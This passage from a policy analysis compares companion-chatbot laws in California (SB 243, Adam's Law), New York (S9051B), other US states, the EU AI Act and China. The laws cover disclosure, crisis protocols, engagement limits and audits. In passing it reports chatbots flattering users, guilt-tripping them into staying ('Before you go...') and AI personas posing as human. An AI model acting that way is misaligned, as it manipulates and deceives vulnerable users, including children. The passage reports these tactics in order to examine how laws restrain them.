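California started with a narrower law, SB 243, in October 2025 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it mainly requires disclosure, crisis protocols and reminders to take breaks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a complementary bill the same year. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology, and promised to work on a new bill.

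He signed that bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it. The table compares California's two laws with New York's, using the text of Adam's Law from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

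| | SB 243 (California, 2025) | S9051B (New York, 2026) | Adam's Law (California, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell known minors, and anyone else who might be misled, that they are talking to AI | Do not let the chatbot pose as human to minors | Remind children periodically that they are talking to AI |
| Crisis response | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Do not promote or facilitate self-harm | Refer children to crisis services, and alert a parent or offer a direct helpline connection if danger is imminent |
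| Emotional behaviour toward minors | No specific limits | Bars claims of emotion, relationships and flattery | Requires reasonable measures against claims of emotion, romance and disproportionate flattery |
| Limits on engagement | A reminder at least every three hours for known minors | Engagement must not override safety guardrails | By default, one hour per session, two hours a day and no push notifications |
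| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence or $15,000 if intentional; children can also sue over actual harm |

Under the law's text, if a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, operators can alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or help the child connect directly to a crisis line. Lecher, however, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

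Adam's Law also turns off memory between conversations by default for children. It exempts information needed for their safety, which avoids the problem with New York's rule. A parent can change the default, and the law has separate provisions for users aged 16 and 17.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special protections for known minors, but most of its new duties do not begin until 1 July 2027. The repeal has no start date of its own, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. Children therefore appear to lose the three-hour reminders for six months before the new limits start.

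From July 2027, any operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A personality update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might qualify, even though it would not cross a company's capability threshold.

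Independent auditors must check that operators follow the law. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that comes later, and further audits follow every two years. The full reports stay confidential, but operators must publish summaries. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so OpenAI and Google will face audits years before most dedicated companion apps.

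### The other states

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to three lawyers at DLA Piper. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists those of New York, California and Hawaii as already in effect. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The New York law in this comparison is an earlier one from 2025, which S9051B leaves in place.

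All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Washington goes further than most on disclosure, requiring operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot should respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

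Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. The exceptions are Rhode Island's law and New York's earlier one. These protections generally require companies to take reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional dependency and tactics such as offering points for continued use. Most apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

Connecticut instead forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is "capable of" certain harmful interactions. This test has the same weakness as a company's capability threshold, because nearly any current model can guilt-trip a user. Courts could avoid banning almost every chatbot for minors by judging the finished product, including its filters, rather than the underlying model.

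### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. It bans an AI system from using certain techniques when all of the following are true:

- The techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
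- They lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Act's explanatory recitals, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. The company doesn't need to have intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

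A romance scam that takes someone's savings would easily meet this test, but a clingy companion app probably would not. In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective line delayed people by 82 seconds, which is hardly significant harm. A regulator could argue that hundreds of such delays together cause dependence and isolation, but it would need evidence of that harm, and the month-long trial found no measurable effect on health.

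Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This makes it easier to bring a case on behalf of a child. Loneliness is not on the list, so a lonely adult would have to argue that it counts as a social situation. This ban also applies only where the harm is significant. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to assess manipulation as a risk, but it does not outlaw particular conversational tactics.

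### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human personality and communication to interact emotionally with users. The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final measures in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

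The measures aim to prevent providers from fostering emotional dependence or manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. They also bar providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. The draft included a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also required companion services to stop promptly, without obstruction, when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword.

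These protections apply to adults too, which is rare elsewhere. But the same regulator polices political content, so chatbots in China must meet its demands for censorship as well as safety. Other governments could copy the rule about leaving without adopting the rest of the system.

### A chatbot that says it will be sad

Suppose a user types "I have to go" and a companion chatbot replies, "I'll be sad if you leave." The table shows one reading of how each law applies.

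| Law | User under 18 | Adult user |
|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051B | Barred as a claim of emotion and an emotional appeal | Allowed after an age check, but barred without one |
| California's SB 243 | Allowed, with AI disclosure and reminders to take breaks | Allowed |
| California's Adam's Law | The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Allowed, unless the operator gives all users children's protections instead of checking ages |
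| EU AI Act | Allowed unless significant harm is reasonably likely | The same, but harm may be harder to prove |
| China's measures | Barred if the chatbot is acting as a partner or relative | Depends on whether regulators think it fosters dependence or obstructs leaving |

The two American approaches differ in what a lawyer has to prove. In New York, sending a prohibited message is itself a violation. Under Adam's Law, a company could defend itself by showing that it had trained and tested the chatbot to avoid such messages and that this one was sent anyway. This standard is more realistic for language models, whose output developers can't fully predict, but it makes violations harder to prove.

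The tactic that worked best in the farewell study, a message such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," claims no emotion and doesn't flatter the user. It may therefore escape New York's list unless the attorney general adds it by regulation. New York's law deals best with the crude pleas that already annoy users. Adam's Law is more likely to cover the tactic because it requires operators to guard against discouraging children from taking breaks.

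### Vague terms and free speech

Critics of S9051B object most often to its wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, according to Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*. The final version dropped that condition, so a remark such as "That's a smart question" could be a violation.

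Supporters can reply that consumer law already relies on broad words such as "deceptive", which regulators and courts define more precisely over time. The attorney general can issue regulations that do the same for flattery. Her office helped write the bill, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported it. But with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might remove all praise rather than wait for clearer rules. California's wording, which targets praise "disproportionate to the context", is also imprecise but allows a tutor to congratulate a pupil.

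A regulation could also allow praise but restrict false agreement, which has clearer links to harm. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, would not target sycophancy at all and tells policymakers not to "scapegoat" it.

Free speech challenges are a bigger legal risk in the United States. Rules against opinions and flattery restrict speech because of its content, and American courts are usually suspicious of such laws. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornographic websites. Neither decision settles whether S9051B would survive a free speech challenge, because the bill uses age checks to restrict conversations that are mostly not sexual.

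New York can argue that it is regulating a product's design rather than anyone's opinions. The Character.AI lawsuit ended before the court made a final ruling on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The state's case looks strongest for restricting false claims that software is human, since companies have little right to deceive customers about what they are selling. It looks weaker for restricting a chatbot from naming its favourite play when a child asks.

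### Age checks and the loss of useful tools

Adults in New York will have to prove their age if they want a chatbot that offers opinions or remembers their problems. This could deter people who use chatbots to discuss something privately. Requirements to delete the data and offer an alternative to government identification reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a company or its contractor still has to handle the check.

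Ambrose proposes a less intrusive system in which parents mark a child's device once and apps check for that signal. California's related approach relies on age information from operating systems and app stores. Operators there can also skip age checks if they give all users the protections meant for children. Both approaches require less of adults than New York's, though a child using a parent's tablet might be treated as an adult.

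The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the New York bill, argues that the bill would cut minors off from educational and general-purpose tools. The final exemptions only partly address this concern, because a tool that can talk about other subjects does not qualify for them. Some companies may ban minors, as Character.AI did from open-ended chats in 2025.

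Children could also lose some emotional support. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A rule that stops a chatbot from asking about feelings might give a withdrawn teenager one less chance to mention a problem.

S9051B still allows a chatbot to respond kindly. If a boy writes that his friends have stopped speaking to him, the chatbot can say that this sounds painful and suggest an adult he could talk to, but it cannot claim to miss him or to be a better friend. Most evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from adults and covers only short periods, so nobody knows how much children would lose under the bill. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, argues that waiting is also dangerous. Bloomberg Government's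 *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes him saying that lawmakers can't keep telling parents "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously".

### Telling users what they already know

The most common rule requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is probably one of the weakest protections against attachment. Replika users know they are talking to software, and so did the participants in the month-long trial who grew sad about parting from the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also found that labeling flattering advice as AI-generated did not weaken its effect.

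Disclosure is still worth having because it is easy to provide and some people are deceived, such as customers of the dating apps that passed off AI personas as human. But a notice can only correct a mistaken belief, so it does little for someone who knows the companion isn't human and still feels guilty about leaving it.

### Adults and scammers

In most American states, an adult can legally use a companion chatbot that tells them it loves them, praises everything they do and pleads with them not to log off. The operator usually has to disclose that the chatbot is AI and respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Most laws on these chatbots treat a bereaved 70-year-old the same as any other adult, although he may be more vulnerable than many teenagers.

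General consumer law fills part of this gap. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on it to allege that the company deceived adults as well as harming children. Such cases take years and come after the harm, whereas companies can know in advance what to avoid if there is a specific rule. A rule for adults could be much narrower than S9051B. For example, it could require companion chatbots to let users leave when they say goodbye, but place no limits on the chatbots' warmth, opinions or memory.

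These laws work best against companies that regulators can identify and find, and that have customers to lose. None of them is likely to stop a scam gang. Its members already commit fraud, so another penalty would hardly deter them, and many operate from countries where an American attorney general can't easily reach them. When a human worker copies messages from a chatbot into a dating app, the victim is also not using an AI companion in the legal sense.
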